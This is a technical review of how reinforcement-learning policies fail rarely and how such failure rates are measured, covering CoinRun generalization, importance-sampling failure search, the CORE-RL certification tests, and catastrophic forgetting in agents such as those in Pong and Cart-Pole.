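An agent trained on enough different situations has fewer opportunities to rely on one familiar path. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much variety this takes. In their game CoinRun, a character must reach a coin at the far end of a level and dies if it touches an obstacle. A program can generate an unlimited number of levels. They trained PPO agents for 256 million steps on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, or on a new level in every episode. They then tested the frozen policies for 10,000 episodes on new levels from the same generator, and repeated the experiment five times.

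These are the results for the better of their two main network designs. An unsolved level means that the agent died or ran out of time:

| Levels in training | Unsolved training levels | Unsolved new levels | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.61% | 33.42% | 55 |
| 500 | 0.84% | 19.75% | 24 |
| 2,000 | 2.18% | 9.08% | 4.2 |
| 4,000 | 2.30% | 4.13% | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 1.96% | 2.23% | 1.1 |
| A new level every episode | 1.89% | 1.71% | 0.9 |

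The agents with the fewest failures in training had the most failures on new levels. A tester who measured the failure rate directly, but only on the 100 training levels, would have chosen the least reliable agents in the table. Counting failures instead of averaging returns doesn't solve the problem if the test covers only familiar conditions.

Since the coin is the only reward, mean return is proportional to the share of levels solved. Agents trained on 4,000 levels earned just under 2% less reward on average on new levels than on their training levels, but failed nearly twice as often. Agents trained on 100 levels earned a third less, so the problem was obvious from the mean.

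The amount of variety needed depends on the task. In a maze game from the same paper, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99.2% of those but only 87.5% of new ones. Cobbe and colleagues needed about 128,000 mazes to close that gap.

### Small changes to the weights

A policy can also be fragile in states that it visits all the time. In this separate mechanism, small changes to the network's weights cause a failure during otherwise normal behaviour. For example, Rahn and colleagues found policies whose return could collapse after a single update.

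Two SAC policies that made a one-legged robot hop forward suggest how fragile and stable policies can have similar returns. One hopped upright and very steadily, though sometimes more slowly. The other had a curved, unstable gait that was sometimes faster but more likely to end in a fall after an update. The reward for extra speed can hide this fragility in the mean return.

The group blended pairs of policies from the same run, and the blends typically kept a similar return. Some pairs consisted of a fragile policy and a more stable one at least 100,000 updates apart. A fragile policy may therefore have a stable alternative that can be reached with little loss of performance, although ordinary training doesn't necessarily move towards it.

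Rahn's team checked each proposed update before accepting it. They simulated many possible next updates from both the old and new policies, ran the resulting policies, and compared the average of the worst returns. If the new policy was clearly worse, they rejected the update. After only 40 updates, this had reduced the risk of collapse more than ordinary TD3 training had. However, the method requires many extra runs for each update.

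Jabs and colleagues looked for a cheaper way. PPO uses a second network, the *critic*, to estimate future reward, and judges each action by how much better it turned out than the critic expected. They replaced the usual critic with one that estimates the whole distribution of returns. They then lowered the score of actions in states where this distribution had heavy tails, as measured by its *kurtosis*. The table compares the standard deviation of returns after a single update, averaged over ten seeds:

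| Task | PPO | Rejecting bad updates | Penalty on kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 413 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 58 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 643 | 196 |

The penalty reduced the spread by 75% in Walker2D, with comparable average returns, but increased it by more than half in HalfCheetah. Jabs's group attributes this difference to how well the ordinary critic tracks actual returns. The correlation between the two was 0.74 in HalfCheetah and between 0.20 and 0.50 in the other tasks, so the penalty may help only where the critic tracks returns poorly, though four tasks are too few to establish this. Without the penalty, the new critic did not help in Walker2D either, and the spread rose to 1,246.

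Policies that learn by copying demonstrations can be just as sensitive. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) found good and bad policies with extremely similar weights. The training loss, which measures how well a policy copies the demonstrations, varied by less than 1% of its range while the reward changed sharply. This is probably because the loss scores each action separately, but when the policy runs, a slightly different action leads to a slightly different state, and the differences can grow.

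For a frozen policy, the most direct risk is a small change to its weights at deployment, such as rounding them to fit on an onboard chip. It is less clear how well tolerance to changed weights predicts tolerance to a changed floor. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026) compared PPO with evolution strategies, which improve a policy by testing many randomly altered copies of it. They measured how far they could disturb a policy's weights before half of the disturbed copies failed the task. Policies trained with evolution strategies tolerated the largest disturbances.

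The group also counted how many disturbed copies solved both the current task and the next one, which could differ in its physics, observations or actions. Methods with a larger share of such copies tended to be better at learning new tasks while remembering old ones. This is some evidence of a connection, but the agents kept learning after each change. A copy counted as solving a task if it reached at least half of the normal return, on a scale where an untrained network scores zero, so a policy that often falls could still qualify.

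The two mechanisms should be distinguishable by the posture that precedes a failure. If rare states cause the failures, most should follow an unusual posture. If the policy's ordinary gait leaves too little margin for error, the agent can misstep from a familiar posture in any episode, as appears to have happened in Rahn's walking trajectories.

### Where the argument fails

A state can be rare in training without being dangerous. Takeovers raised the Ant's failure rate only to between 2.7% and 3.5% for SAC and PPO. Lan and colleagues attribute this to its four legs, which make it harder to knock over. A poor action in an unfamiliar state may only slow such a body down, so a policy can be imperfect in many rare states and still be reliable.

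Some networks also learn rules that carry over to states they have never visited. In *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2025) studied planning problems in which one set of rules covers many instances. Earlier researchers had used combinatorial search to find policies that provably solve every instance of such a problem. Ståhlberg et al. examined when reinforcement learning can do the same. They concluded that the remaining limitations come from what their graph neural networks can represent and from a conflict between generality and optimality, and have little to do with the learning algorithms.

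In some of these problems, no policy is both general and optimal, so a designer who insists on the highest possible return may have to give up a policy that works everywhere. Walking is different, because nobody can give a humanoid's network a short list of exact rules that covers every floor and posture.

Deliberately varied training weakens the first step of the argument because it makes otherwise rare states common in the data. Agents that saw a new CoinRun level in every episode showed no gap between training and test performance. However, varied training protects only against the kinds of variation it includes, and the test levels came from the same generator as the training levels.

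The mean return usually reveals a change that affects every episode. A floor that is slippery everywhere alters every stride, as did the noise that sharply reduced HalfCheetah's returns. The altered Amidar games, the takeovers, the icy maze and the new CoinRun levels also put every test episode under the new conditions. The mean is more likely to stay level when the disturbance is local or occasional, such as one wet patch on a large floor. Testing the whole argument at once would require introducing such a disturbance in a small share of episodes and reporting both the mean return and the failure rate.

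In some states, no policy can prevent a failure. If the humanoid enters the lean with its torso already too far over to recover, $f$ is 100% no matter how much it has trained on the lean. It could then reduce these falls only by entering the lean less often.

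## How a low failure rate is measured

To find out whether a slippery floor makes a humanoid robot fall more often, a tester has to estimate the probability of a fall on both the slippery floor and the normal one. Both probabilities are small, so short tests estimate them poorly. For example, a policy whose failure rate has risen to 1% still has a 37% chance of completing 100 test episodes without a failure.

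### How many episodes a test needs

Suppose a tester runs $N$ independent episodes and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is $q$, this happens with probability $(1-q)^N$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $q$ at which that probability drops to 5%:

$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/N}$$

If a policy completes $N$ independent episodes without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is close to $3/N$. It takes 299 clean episodes to show a rate below 1%, and 2,995 to show one below 0.1%. The 95% refers to the test procedure: a policy with a failure rate of 1% or more has less than a 5% chance of completing 299 episodes without a failure.

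If the policy does fail in some episodes, the tester can use the *Clopper-Pearson bound*, which two statisticians published in 1934. For $k$ failures in $N$ episodes, it is the rate at which $k$ or fewer failures would have probability $\delta$:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{N}{j}\, q_{\max}^{\,j}\,(1-q_{\max})^{N-j} = \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is 0.05 for 95% confidence, and with $k = 0$ the formula reduces to the one above. The bound holds for any number of episodes and any true rate. The standard approximation, which adds a multiple of the standard error to the observed rate, is unreliable when failures are rare. For example, it gives an upper bound of zero after a test with no failures.

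GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, a procedure for testing policies from outside vendors, calculated how many episodes it takes to show a failure rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence:

| Failures seen | Episodes needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 184 | 2.7% |
| 20 | 538 | 3.7% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

A policy that is only slightly better than required needs a very long test. GS and colleagues suggest saving effort by adding episodes only while a pass still looks feasible. However, the Clopper-Pearson bound assumes that the tester fixed the number of episodes in advance. Suppose a tester passes a policy after 45 episodes without a failure, and otherwise continues to 77 episodes and allows one failure in total. A policy that fails exactly 5% of the time would then pass about 14.5% of the time, instead of the intended maximum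 of 10%, and every further look at the results would raise that chance.

Comparing failure rates under two sets of conditions takes even more episodes. A tester needs roughly 18,500 episodes under each set of conditions to have an 80% chance of detecting that the failure rate has doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

### A humanoid that fell once in 110,000 episodes

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) showed in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* how quickly these numbers become unmanageable. The DeepMind team trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling, and racing cars to drive without hitting a wall. Each humanoid episode began in one of about 60 million standing poses, and each driving episode used a randomly generated track. The tests used the same distributions of poses and tracks throughout, so changed conditions didn't cause the failures.

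Five agents were trained for each task. After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, the median humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A random test as long as training would have about a 6.5% chance of missing every failure, and a test of ordinary length would almost certainly miss them all.

The group therefore trained a second network to predict which starting states are dangerous. The finished policy failed too rarely to provide examples of failure, so they took them from earlier, weaker checkpoints. For every training episode, they had a record of the starting state, the stage of training, the amount of random noise in the actions, and whether the agent failed. They dropped the earliest part of training, when the agent failed very often, and trained the predictor on the last 200,000 humanoid episodes, which required no new simulation.

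To look for a failure, they drew 10,000 starting poses, ran the policy only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this with new poses until the humanoid fell. For driving they drew 1,000 tracks at a time. As a simpler alternative, they replayed the starting states that had caused failures in training. The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find one failure:

| Method | Driving | Humanoid |
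|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Replaying training failures | not useful | 10,000 |
| Failure predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Median speed-up from the predictor | 198 times | 3,100 times |

For the humanoid, this cut the expected search time from 77 hours to 6 minutes, or to 76 minutes including training the predictor. Replaying old failures worked less well because an agent can learn to handle the exact starts where it once failed and still fail from others. For one of the five humanoids, none of the old starts caused a fall.

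### From finding failures to estimating their rate

A search like this greatly exaggerates the failure rate, since it deliberately picks dangerous starts. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by giving each failure a weight. If $p_I(x)$ is the probability of a starting state $x$ in normal use and $p_T(x)$ its probability in the test, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat{q} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, c_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{p_I(x_i)}{p_T(x_i)}$$

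where $c_i$ is 1 if episode $i$ ends in failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average as long as the test can reach every start from which the policy might fail.

Suppose that one in 1,000 episodes starts with the humanoid leaning, that the policy falls in half of these, and that it never falls otherwise. Its failure rate is 0.05%, and a random test of 1,000 episodes has a 61% chance of producing no falls. Now suppose the tester draws 500 of the 1,000 starts from the leaning ones and the rest as usual. About 250 episodes end in a fall. Leaning starts are about 500 times as common as in normal use, so the tester counts each fall as 1/500 of a fall, and the estimate is 250/500 divided by 1,000, or 0.05%. Its standard error is about 5% of the true rate. Random testing would need about 670,000 episodes to be as precise.

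Uesato and colleagues proved that the most precise estimate comes from choosing each start with a probability proportional to $p_I(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $p_I(x)$ is the start's ordinary probability and $f(x)$ is the probability of failing from it. In practice, they drew ordinary starts and kept each one with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk. An inaccurate predictor makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as the predicted risk is never zero where failure is possible.

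For driving, importance sampling needed 750 episodes to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time, while random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, the figures were 15,000 and 510,000. These 14-fold and 34-fold reductions are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because an estimate has to account for every kind of failure, not only the easiest to provoke.

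The group also used the method to choose between 50 humanoid checkpoints from one training run. After 500,000 random test episodes in total, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so random testing could not rank those 36. With the failure predictor, the group found a checkpoint more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would select on average. Checking this result required 160,000 random episodes per checkpoint, or 8 million in total, which took 231 days of processor time.

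### When the predictor misses a kind of failure

Suppose the same humanoid also falls in half of the episodes that begin with its torso twisted, and that one start in 1,000 is twisted. Its true failure rate is then 0.1%. If the tester knows only about leaning starts, the 1,000 test episodes include an average of 0.5 twisted starts and 0.25 falls from them. In about 78% of such tests, no twisted start ends in a fall, and the estimate is about 0.05%, half the true rate. The standard error is misleadingly small because it reflects only the observed falls. In the other tests, a single fall from a twisted start has a weight of about 2, a thousand times the weight of a fall from a lean, and raises the estimate to about 0.25%.

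The weight stays at 2 only because half of the starts come from the normal distribution. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use this kind of mixture to obtain a guaranteed bound. If a share $\alpha$ of the starts comes from the suspected danger zone and the rest from the normal distribution, no weight can exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$. The Clopper-Pearson bound no longer applies, since it assumes that every failure counts as exactly one. Dietrich and colleagues derive a replacement that holds with confidence $1-\beta$:

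$$q \le \hat{q} + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat{V}\ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$$

Here $\hat{V}$ is the variance of the weighted outcomes in the sample. The last term allows for dangerous starts that the sample may have missed, and it can be large. In the humanoid example, it is 1.7% at 95% confidence, whereas 1,000 episodes of ordinary testing without a failure would give a bound of 0.3%. The method becomes more useful in longer tests because, with a well-chosen danger zone, the gap between the bound and the true rate shrinks almost in proportion to $1/N$, compared with $1/\sqrt{N}$ for ordinary counting. Dietrich and colleagues observed roughly these two rates in a simulation of a car braking behind another.

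Uesato and colleagues had no such guarantee. They argue that their predictor must have covered all the important failures, because otherwise the rare heavy weights would have made the estimates erratic. That is reasonable evidence for their two tasks, but they could judge the estimates only because they had measured the true rates separately. This took 20 million random episodes for the humanoid, and a tester who can run that many doesn't need the predictor.

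### Do weak and strong checkpoints fail alike?

The whole approach assumes that early checkpoints fail in ways related to the failures of the finished policy. Uesato and colleagues illustrate what this requires with a simple model in which the probability of failure is a product:

$$f(x, \theta) = g(x)\, h(\theta)$$

The first factor, $g$, depends only on the starting state $x$, and the second, $h$, depends only on the checkpoint $\theta$. A weak checkpoint that fails 1,000 times as often supplies examples of failure 1,000 times as fast, and all of them help the predictor learn $g$. An error in $h$ doesn't matter, because it multiplies every predicted risk by the same number, which changes neither the ranking of the starts nor the weighted estimate.

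Real policies don't follow this model exactly. If training removes one kind of failure and leaves or creates another, the predictor will direct testing to starts that are no longer dangerous. This does less damage because a predictor trained on weaker checkpoints tends to overestimate risk, and the one for the humanoid also gives higher estimates for poses unlike any in its training data. The group also suggests running a random test alongside and relying on it if it finds several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

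An independent test gave mixed results. Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, trained simulated cars to brake for an obstacle. In the simpler task only the car's initial speed varied, and in the harder one the road also had a patch with different friction. The figures are the average numbers of episodes needed to find a failure:

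| Method | Simple task | Task with a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 10,738 | 22,252 |
| Failure predictor | 6 | 36 |
| Model of past failures | 3,991 | 4 |
| Both | 3 | 5 |

The predictor again produced large speed-ups, but Vardhan and Sztipanovits report that its quality varied greatly and depended on the training process. They attribute this to policies not improving steadily, which can make earlier failures a poor guide to later ones. Limiting the size of each update hardly helped. Uesato and colleagues had also found that their humanoids' reliability rose and fell during training.

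The *model of past failures* in the table is a statistical distribution fitted to the starting conditions of earlier failures. The tester draws new starting conditions from it. It did badly on the simple task, probably because the recorded failures were far from those of the finished policy. In the combined method, the tester adds newly found failures to the model, so the search gradually relies less on the weaker checkpoints. These experiments measured only how fast a tester finds a failure, so they give little evidence about whether the search covers all failures.

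Several methods from 2026 address the same problem in language models. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* describes the *cross-entropy method*, in which the tester samples some inputs, shifts the sampling towards those that led to errors, and repeats. The method needs no weaker model, but it needs some failures to start from. Uesato and colleagues rejected it for the humanoid because collecting enough falls would have taken far more than 300,000 episodes.

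*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) is closer to Uesato's approach. It amplifies a fine-tuned model's tendency to fail, measures the higher failure rate, and extrapolates to the original model. In one example, 1,024 outputs from the amplified model contained 124 failures. The extrapolation assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate changes linearly with the amount of amplification. Importance sampling on the same outputs provides a cross-check without that assumption, but misses failures that the amplified model rarely produces. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem *under-coverage*, which can make the importance weights explode or the estimate collapse even though the tester sees many more failures overall.

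### Reweighting for changed conditions

If only the starting states change, a tester can often reuse old episodes. The failure rate is an average over starting states:

$$q(\pi) = \int p_I(x)\, f(x)\, dx$$

A new distribution of starts changes $p_I$ but not $f$, because a humanoid that starts in a given lean on the same floor is as likely to fall as before. Suppose the humanoid falls in half of the episodes that start in a lean, and the share of episodes that start this way rises from 0.1% to 2%. Falls from leaning starts then rise from 0.05% to 1% of all episodes, which the tester can calculate by reweighting the old episodes. This works only if the old test included enough of the starts that are now common. If no old episode began with the humanoid on one knee, reweighting cannot show how often it falls from that position.

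A slippery floor changes $f$. The policy might now fall in 80% of leaning starts and 1% of upright ones. The tester can't get these rates from dry-floor episodes and has to run new episodes on the slippery floor. A failure predictor from dry-floor training can still help the tester choose the starts. If it predicts the wrong starts as dangerous on the new floor, the estimate becomes less precise but is still correct on average.

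A tester can treat some changes in dynamics as changes in starting state. Dietrich and colleagues point out that an uncertain physical parameter can count as part of the starting state if it stays constant during an episode. If the tester draws a new friction value for each episode, each start consists of a posture and a friction value, and reweighting can predict the failure rate for any mix of floors within the tested range. It can't predict the failure rate on a floor more slippery than any in the test.

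*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) extends the calculation to disturbances during an episode, such as rough terrain under a four-legged robot. Its risk predictor learns from the current policy's failures, so it doesn't depend on weaker checkpoints. Each disturbance has a ratio of its normal probability to its probability in the test, and the episode's weight is the product of these ratios. The weight can become extreme. If 100 disturbances each have a ratio of 1.1, it is nearly 14,000. The calculation is valid only if the rest of the dynamics stay the same.

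### CORE-RL

GS and colleagues avoid reweighting and simply run many episodes under each set of conditions. Their CORE-RL procedure is for a buyer who can send observations to a vendor's policy and receive actions, but can't inspect its network or training. The buyer specifies the task, a safety budget and a tolerated failure rate. An episode counts as a failure if the policy doesn't complete the task or if its total safety cost exceeds the budget:

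$$F(\tau) = \text{not Goal}(\tau)\ \text{ or }\ \sum_t C(s_t, a_t) > d$$

Here $C$ is the safety cost at each step and $d$ is the budget, which GS and colleagues set to 100. They ran 10,000 episodes per condition and calculated a Clopper-Pearson bound on the failure rate. A policy passed if the bound was at most 5%.

Counting task failures together with safety violations prevents a policy from looking safe just because it does nothing useful. In one task, the four-legged Ant has to run without exceeding a speed limit. Without noise in its observations, the PPO policy broke the safety budget in 97.5% of episodes. With a small amount of random noise, it never broke the budget, but it failed at the task in 85.7% of episodes.

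The combined definition also matters when both kinds of failure are rare. In a task where a car drives to a goal past hazards, a policy trained with TRPO-Lagrangian failed the task in 1.64% of episodes and exceeded the safety budget in 3.00%. (TRPO is an algorithm related to PPO, and the Lagrangian version adjusts a penalty during training to limit the average safety cost.) The policy would have passed on either rate alone, but 4.60% of episodes had at least one of these failures, with an upper bound of 5.10%, so it narrowly missed passing.

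### Mass and friction

GS and colleagues tested the car's policies with mass and friction each multiplied by 0.75, 1.00 or 1.25, which makes nine combinations. To keep 90% confidence for all nine bounds at once, they divided the permitted 10% error equally among them, a method called the Bonferroni correction. These are the TRPO-Lagrangian policy's failure rates:

| | Friction × 0.75 | Friction × 1.00 | Friction × 1.25 |
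|---|---|---|---|
| Mass × 0.75 | 5.25% | 4.78% | 4.59% |
| Mass × 1.00 | 4.68% | 4.81% | 4.80% |
| Mass × 1.25 | 4.61% | 4.64% | 4.67% |

These results are not good evidence that changing mass and friction made the policy less reliable. It failed the test in all nine combinations, including the one with normal mass and friction, where its failure rate was 4.81% and the upper bound 5.32%. The highest failure rate in the table is 0.44 percentage points above the 4.81% rate, or about 1.4 standard errors, which is unremarkable for the largest of eight differences. A separate batch of 10,000 episodes under normal conditions had a failure rate of 4.60%.

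For the other three policies, friction did matter. With the car's mass unchanged, their failure rates were:

| Policy | Friction × 0.75 | Friction × 1.00 | Friction × 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 18.3% | 19.9% | 21.6% |
| TRPO | 17.9% | 20.1% | 21.5% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 18.0% | 14.5% | 11.1% |

More friction led to more safety violations with PPO and TRPO, but helped the PPO-Lagrangian policy complete the task. Every policy in the table was far above 5% from the start, so the "fail" verdicts don't show these opposite effects.

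Verdicts can also mislead in the other direction. The TRPO-Lagrangian car failed the test with no action delay, when its failure rate was 4.60%, but passed with a five-step delay, when the rate was 4.20%. GS and colleagues nevertheless describe it as unreliable under delays. The delay reduced its average reward by about 20% but did not reduce its reliability.

Other changes did far more harm. When GS and colleagues rearranged the car's surroundings, the same policy's failure rate rose from 4.60% to 18.9% after a mild change and to 15.8% after one they call hard. Slight random noise in the observations raised the failure rate to 74% and lowered the average reward from 23 to below zero.

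### Failures that rose faster than return fell

The Ant results contain some of the most direct evidence that a frozen policy can lose reliability much faster than performance. GS and colleagues disturbed the TRPO-Lagrangian Ant's observations, its actions or both at every step, within a fixed limit for each component:

| Limit for actions | Limit for observations | Average return | Failure rate | Upper bound |
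|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2,881 | 0.76% | 0.98% |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 2,724 | 1.72% | 2.04% |
| 0.06 | 0 | 2,546 | 3.45% | 3.89% |
| 0.03 | 0.06 | 2,447 | 3.64% | 4.09% |
| 0.06 | 0.06 | 2,292 | 6.35% | 6.93% |

With both limits at 0.03, the average return fell by 5% while failures more than doubled. With both at 0.06, the return fell by 20% and failures increased more than eightfold. These differences are far too large to be due to chance. The disturbances affected every episode, so some of the lost return probably came from slower running rather than from failures. Only the last row failed the 5% test, so a policy can keep its certificate while its failure rate rises almost fivefold.

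The procedure also calculates a lower bound on average reward, but for the car this bound was too loose to be useful, at −277 when the average reward was 23. The bound uses Hoeffding's inequality, so it loosens as the range of possible returns widens, and the published figures imply an assumed range of about 20,000 points. The failure rate is easier to bound because each outcome is either 0 or 1.

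### What a certificate covers

A CORE-RL certificate applies only to one frozen policy, one definition of failure and the conditions tested. GS and colleagues call the set of certified conditions the policy's *operational design domain* and draw it as a region on a map of noise levels. They tested only the grid points on this map and interpolated between them. The policy's behaviour may not change smoothly between those points, since the car did worse in mildly changed surroundings than in hard ones. The mass and friction tests used the usual surroundings with no added noise, so they don't cover a light car in an unfamiliar layout.

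The measured failure rate can depend as much on the definition of failure as on the test conditions. The Lagrangian policies were trained with a limit of 25 on their average safety cost, but the test counted an episode as a failure only if its cost exceeded 100. For the Ant under bounded disturbances, the upper bound on the failure rate, averaged over nine conditions, was 3.2% with a per-episode limit of 100, 38% with a limit of 50, and 80% with a limit of 25.

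GS and colleagues trained each policy with only one random seed, so the results can't show whether TRPO-Lagrangian generally produces more reliable policies than PPO.

Testing more conditions quickly increases the number of episodes needed when the tolerated failure rate is low. To certify a rate of at most 0.1% under each of nine conditions, with 90% confidence in all nine results together, a tester needs 4,498 episodes without a failure under each condition, or 40,482 in total. A policy ten times as reliable as required, with a true failure rate of one in 10,000 episodes, would have only about a 2% chance of completing them all without a failure, so it would usually need a longer test.

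## How failures decline with more training

A policy that learns from its failures has fewer to learn from as it improves. Lowering a failure rate from 1% to 0.1% may therefore take far more training than lowering it from 10% to 1%. A simple model can illustrate the scale, but real training can break each of its assumptions.

### A model of the decline

Suppose that a policy learns to avoid failure only from episodes that end in failure, and that each of these cuts its failure rate by a fixed proportion $c$. An episode fails with probability $p$ and then lowers $p$ by $cp$, so the average change per episode is $-cp^2$. Starting from a failure rate of $p_0$, the rate after $n$ training episodes is roughly

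$$p(n) = \frac{p_0}{1 + c\,p_0\,n}$$

If the policy fails in 10% of episodes at first and each failure cuts the rate by 1%, the decline looks like this:

| Training episodes | Failure rate | Failures so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 |
| 9,000 | 1% | about 230 |
| 99,000 | 0.1% | about 460 |
| 999,000 | 0.01% | about 690 |

Each tenfold reduction takes about 230 failures, but the policy needs ten times as many episodes as before to produce them.

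The later reductions in failure rate would hardly show on the learning curve. If a failed episode earns 500 points instead of 1,000, cutting the failure rate from 1% to 0.1% over 90,000 training episodes raises the mean score by only 4.5 points.

### What changes the pace

The failure rate declines faster if the policy also learns from episodes in which it doesn't fail. For example, a humanoid that stumbles but stays upright still gets data on how to recover. In the extreme case, every episode would be equally instructive and would cut the failure rate by the same proportion, so each tenfold reduction would take the same number of episodes.

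The decline is slower if there are many kinds of failure and learning about one doesn't help with the others. Suppose the initial 10% failure rate consists of ten unrelated kinds, each with a rate of 1%. Each kind then follows its own curve, and the total rate takes 90,000 episodes to reach 1% instead of 9,000.

The failure rate can also stop declining before it reaches zero. If one episode in 1,000 begins in a state from which no policy could recover, more training can't reduce the rate below 0.1%.

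### A robot that inserts books

For a measured decline, Liu, Patamia and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Residual Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Book Insertion*, give training figures for a simulated robot arm. The arm has to push a book into a narrow slot on a shelf, let go of it, and then push it fully into place within 10 seconds. A hand-written controller supplies the basic motion from the geometry of the shelf. A PPO policy adds small corrections and decides when to let go. The figures come from three training runs:

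| | First third of training (10 million steps) | Final checkpoint (30 million steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Success, all positions | 92.71% | 96.48% |
| Failure, all positions | 7.29% | 3.52% |
| Success, hardest position | about 76% | about 88% |
| Failure, hardest position | about 24% | about 12% |

Tripling the amount of training roughly halved the failure rate. This decline is a little slower than the model's best case, in which the rate would fall to a third, or about 2.4%, but two data points are too few to determine the curve's shape. The final part of training brought little further improvement.

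These success rates were measured during training, while the policy was still changing and trying out random variations. Echevarrieta and colleagues cite evidence that estimates from training data tend to be more optimistic than those from separate tests. About halfway through training, Liu's group also widened the range of errors in the book's starting position and in the robot's joints. This probably made the task harder, so the failure rate might have fallen further if the conditions had stayed the same.

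Failure rates of finished policies varied considerably with the test conditions. Policies failed in 6.7% of 2,000 fixed test cases when the slot had 3 millimetres of spare room, as in training, and in 1.5% of 512 cases when it had 3.84 millimetres. On a physical arm, the policy failed in 11 of 30 trials. Liu and colleagues attribute part of the gap between simulation and the physical arm to neighbouring books, which can shift on a real shelf but were fixed in the simulation.

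Failure rates in the tightest slots may be close to the kind of floor described above. Policies failed in about 46% of cases with 2 millimetres of room and 91% with 1 millimetre. Small corrections can't make up for a lack of room, but these policies had never trained on slots this tight and might have improved somewhat with practice.

### How success can lead to forgetting

The model assumes that a policy never unlearns anything. A neural network can unlearn behaviour, because each update changes weights that it uses in every state. If certain states disappear from the training data, later updates can degrade the network's behaviour in them without correction. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*, where "catastrophic" refers to how much the network forgets, not to the kind of failure.

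*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018; first circulated in 2016) argued that a policy's success at avoiding disasters leads it to repeat them. As the policy improves, disasters become a vanishing share of its data. It gradually forgets that they are bad, drifts back towards them, and has to experience them again.

A replay buffer only delays this. Suppose a buffer holds the last million steps, or 1,000 full-length humanoid episodes. At a failure rate of 1%, about ten of these episodes end in a fall, but at 0.01%, the buffer contains no falls about 90% of the time.

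Lipton's group demonstrated the effect in a tiny game, *Adventure Seeker*. A player stands on a slope and moves left or right, with some random slippage. The player earns more reward the higher it stands, but dies if it falls off the top. Moving right below a certain point and left above it is enough to solve the game. DQN agents quickly learned a good policy and stopped dying. With further training, they began to move right everywhere and fell off the top.

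In the Cart-Pole task, in which a cart has to balance a pole, the DQN agents settled at a constant failure rate. Perfect play is possible in this task too, so the failures were avoidable.

Adding forgetting to the model produces a similar plateau. Suppose each failure still cuts the failure rate by 1%, but every episode also raises it by 0.001% of its current value. The two effects cancel out at one failure in 1,000 episodes, so the rate stays at 0.1% however long training continues. Only slower forgetting or more learning from each failure can lower it.

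Lipton and colleagues found that training more often on stored failures gave no improvement over ordinary DQN, which suggests that missing examples are not the whole problem. Adding a second network that predicts whether a disaster will happen within a given number of steps did help. This network learns from separate stores of dangerous and safe states, which keep the old examples, and its prediction lowers the value that the agent assigns to risky states.

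In Cart-Pole, this worked reliably only when the warning came early enough. A warning five steps before the pole fell was too late to prevent the fall, so the group extended the range to 20 steps. An agent apparently has to remember both the failure and the earlier states from which it could still have avoided it. In the Atari game Seaquest, agents with the second network still died about as often as those without it, even with the early warning, though they earned more reward.

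### Pong with learning switched off

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested more directly whether continued learning causes such failures. They defined a catastrophe in Pong as the player's paddle coming close to the bottom of the screen. A human watched the first hours of training, blocked every such move and penalized the agent for trying. A classifier trained on the human's decisions then took over. It blocked every catastrophe, so the group counted the agent's attempts instead.

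The agents used A3C, an algorithm closely related to A2C. At first, they attempted a catastrophe about once every 166 frames. After 200,000 frames, they did so about once every 100,000 frames, a 600-fold reduction. But the attempts never stopped entirely, and still occurred about once per 100 episodes.

To find out why, the group switched off learning, random choice of actions, or both:

| Choice of actions | Learning | Attempted catastrophes per episode (standard error) |
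|---|---|---|
| Random, by the policy's probabilities | On | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Always the preferred action | On | 0.079 (0.017) |
| Random, by the policy's probabilities | Off | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always the preferred action | Off | 0 (0) |

Random choice can't be the main cause, since removing it while learning continued made attempts more frequent. When learning was switched off, attempts fell to a quarter if actions were still chosen randomly and to zero if they weren't. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability that it would choose a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3.

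The test shows that continued updates matter. Saunders and colleagues conclude that agents fail because they forget about catastrophes once these become rare, but the test doesn't establish this, since ordinary changes in the policy from one update to the next could produce the same table.

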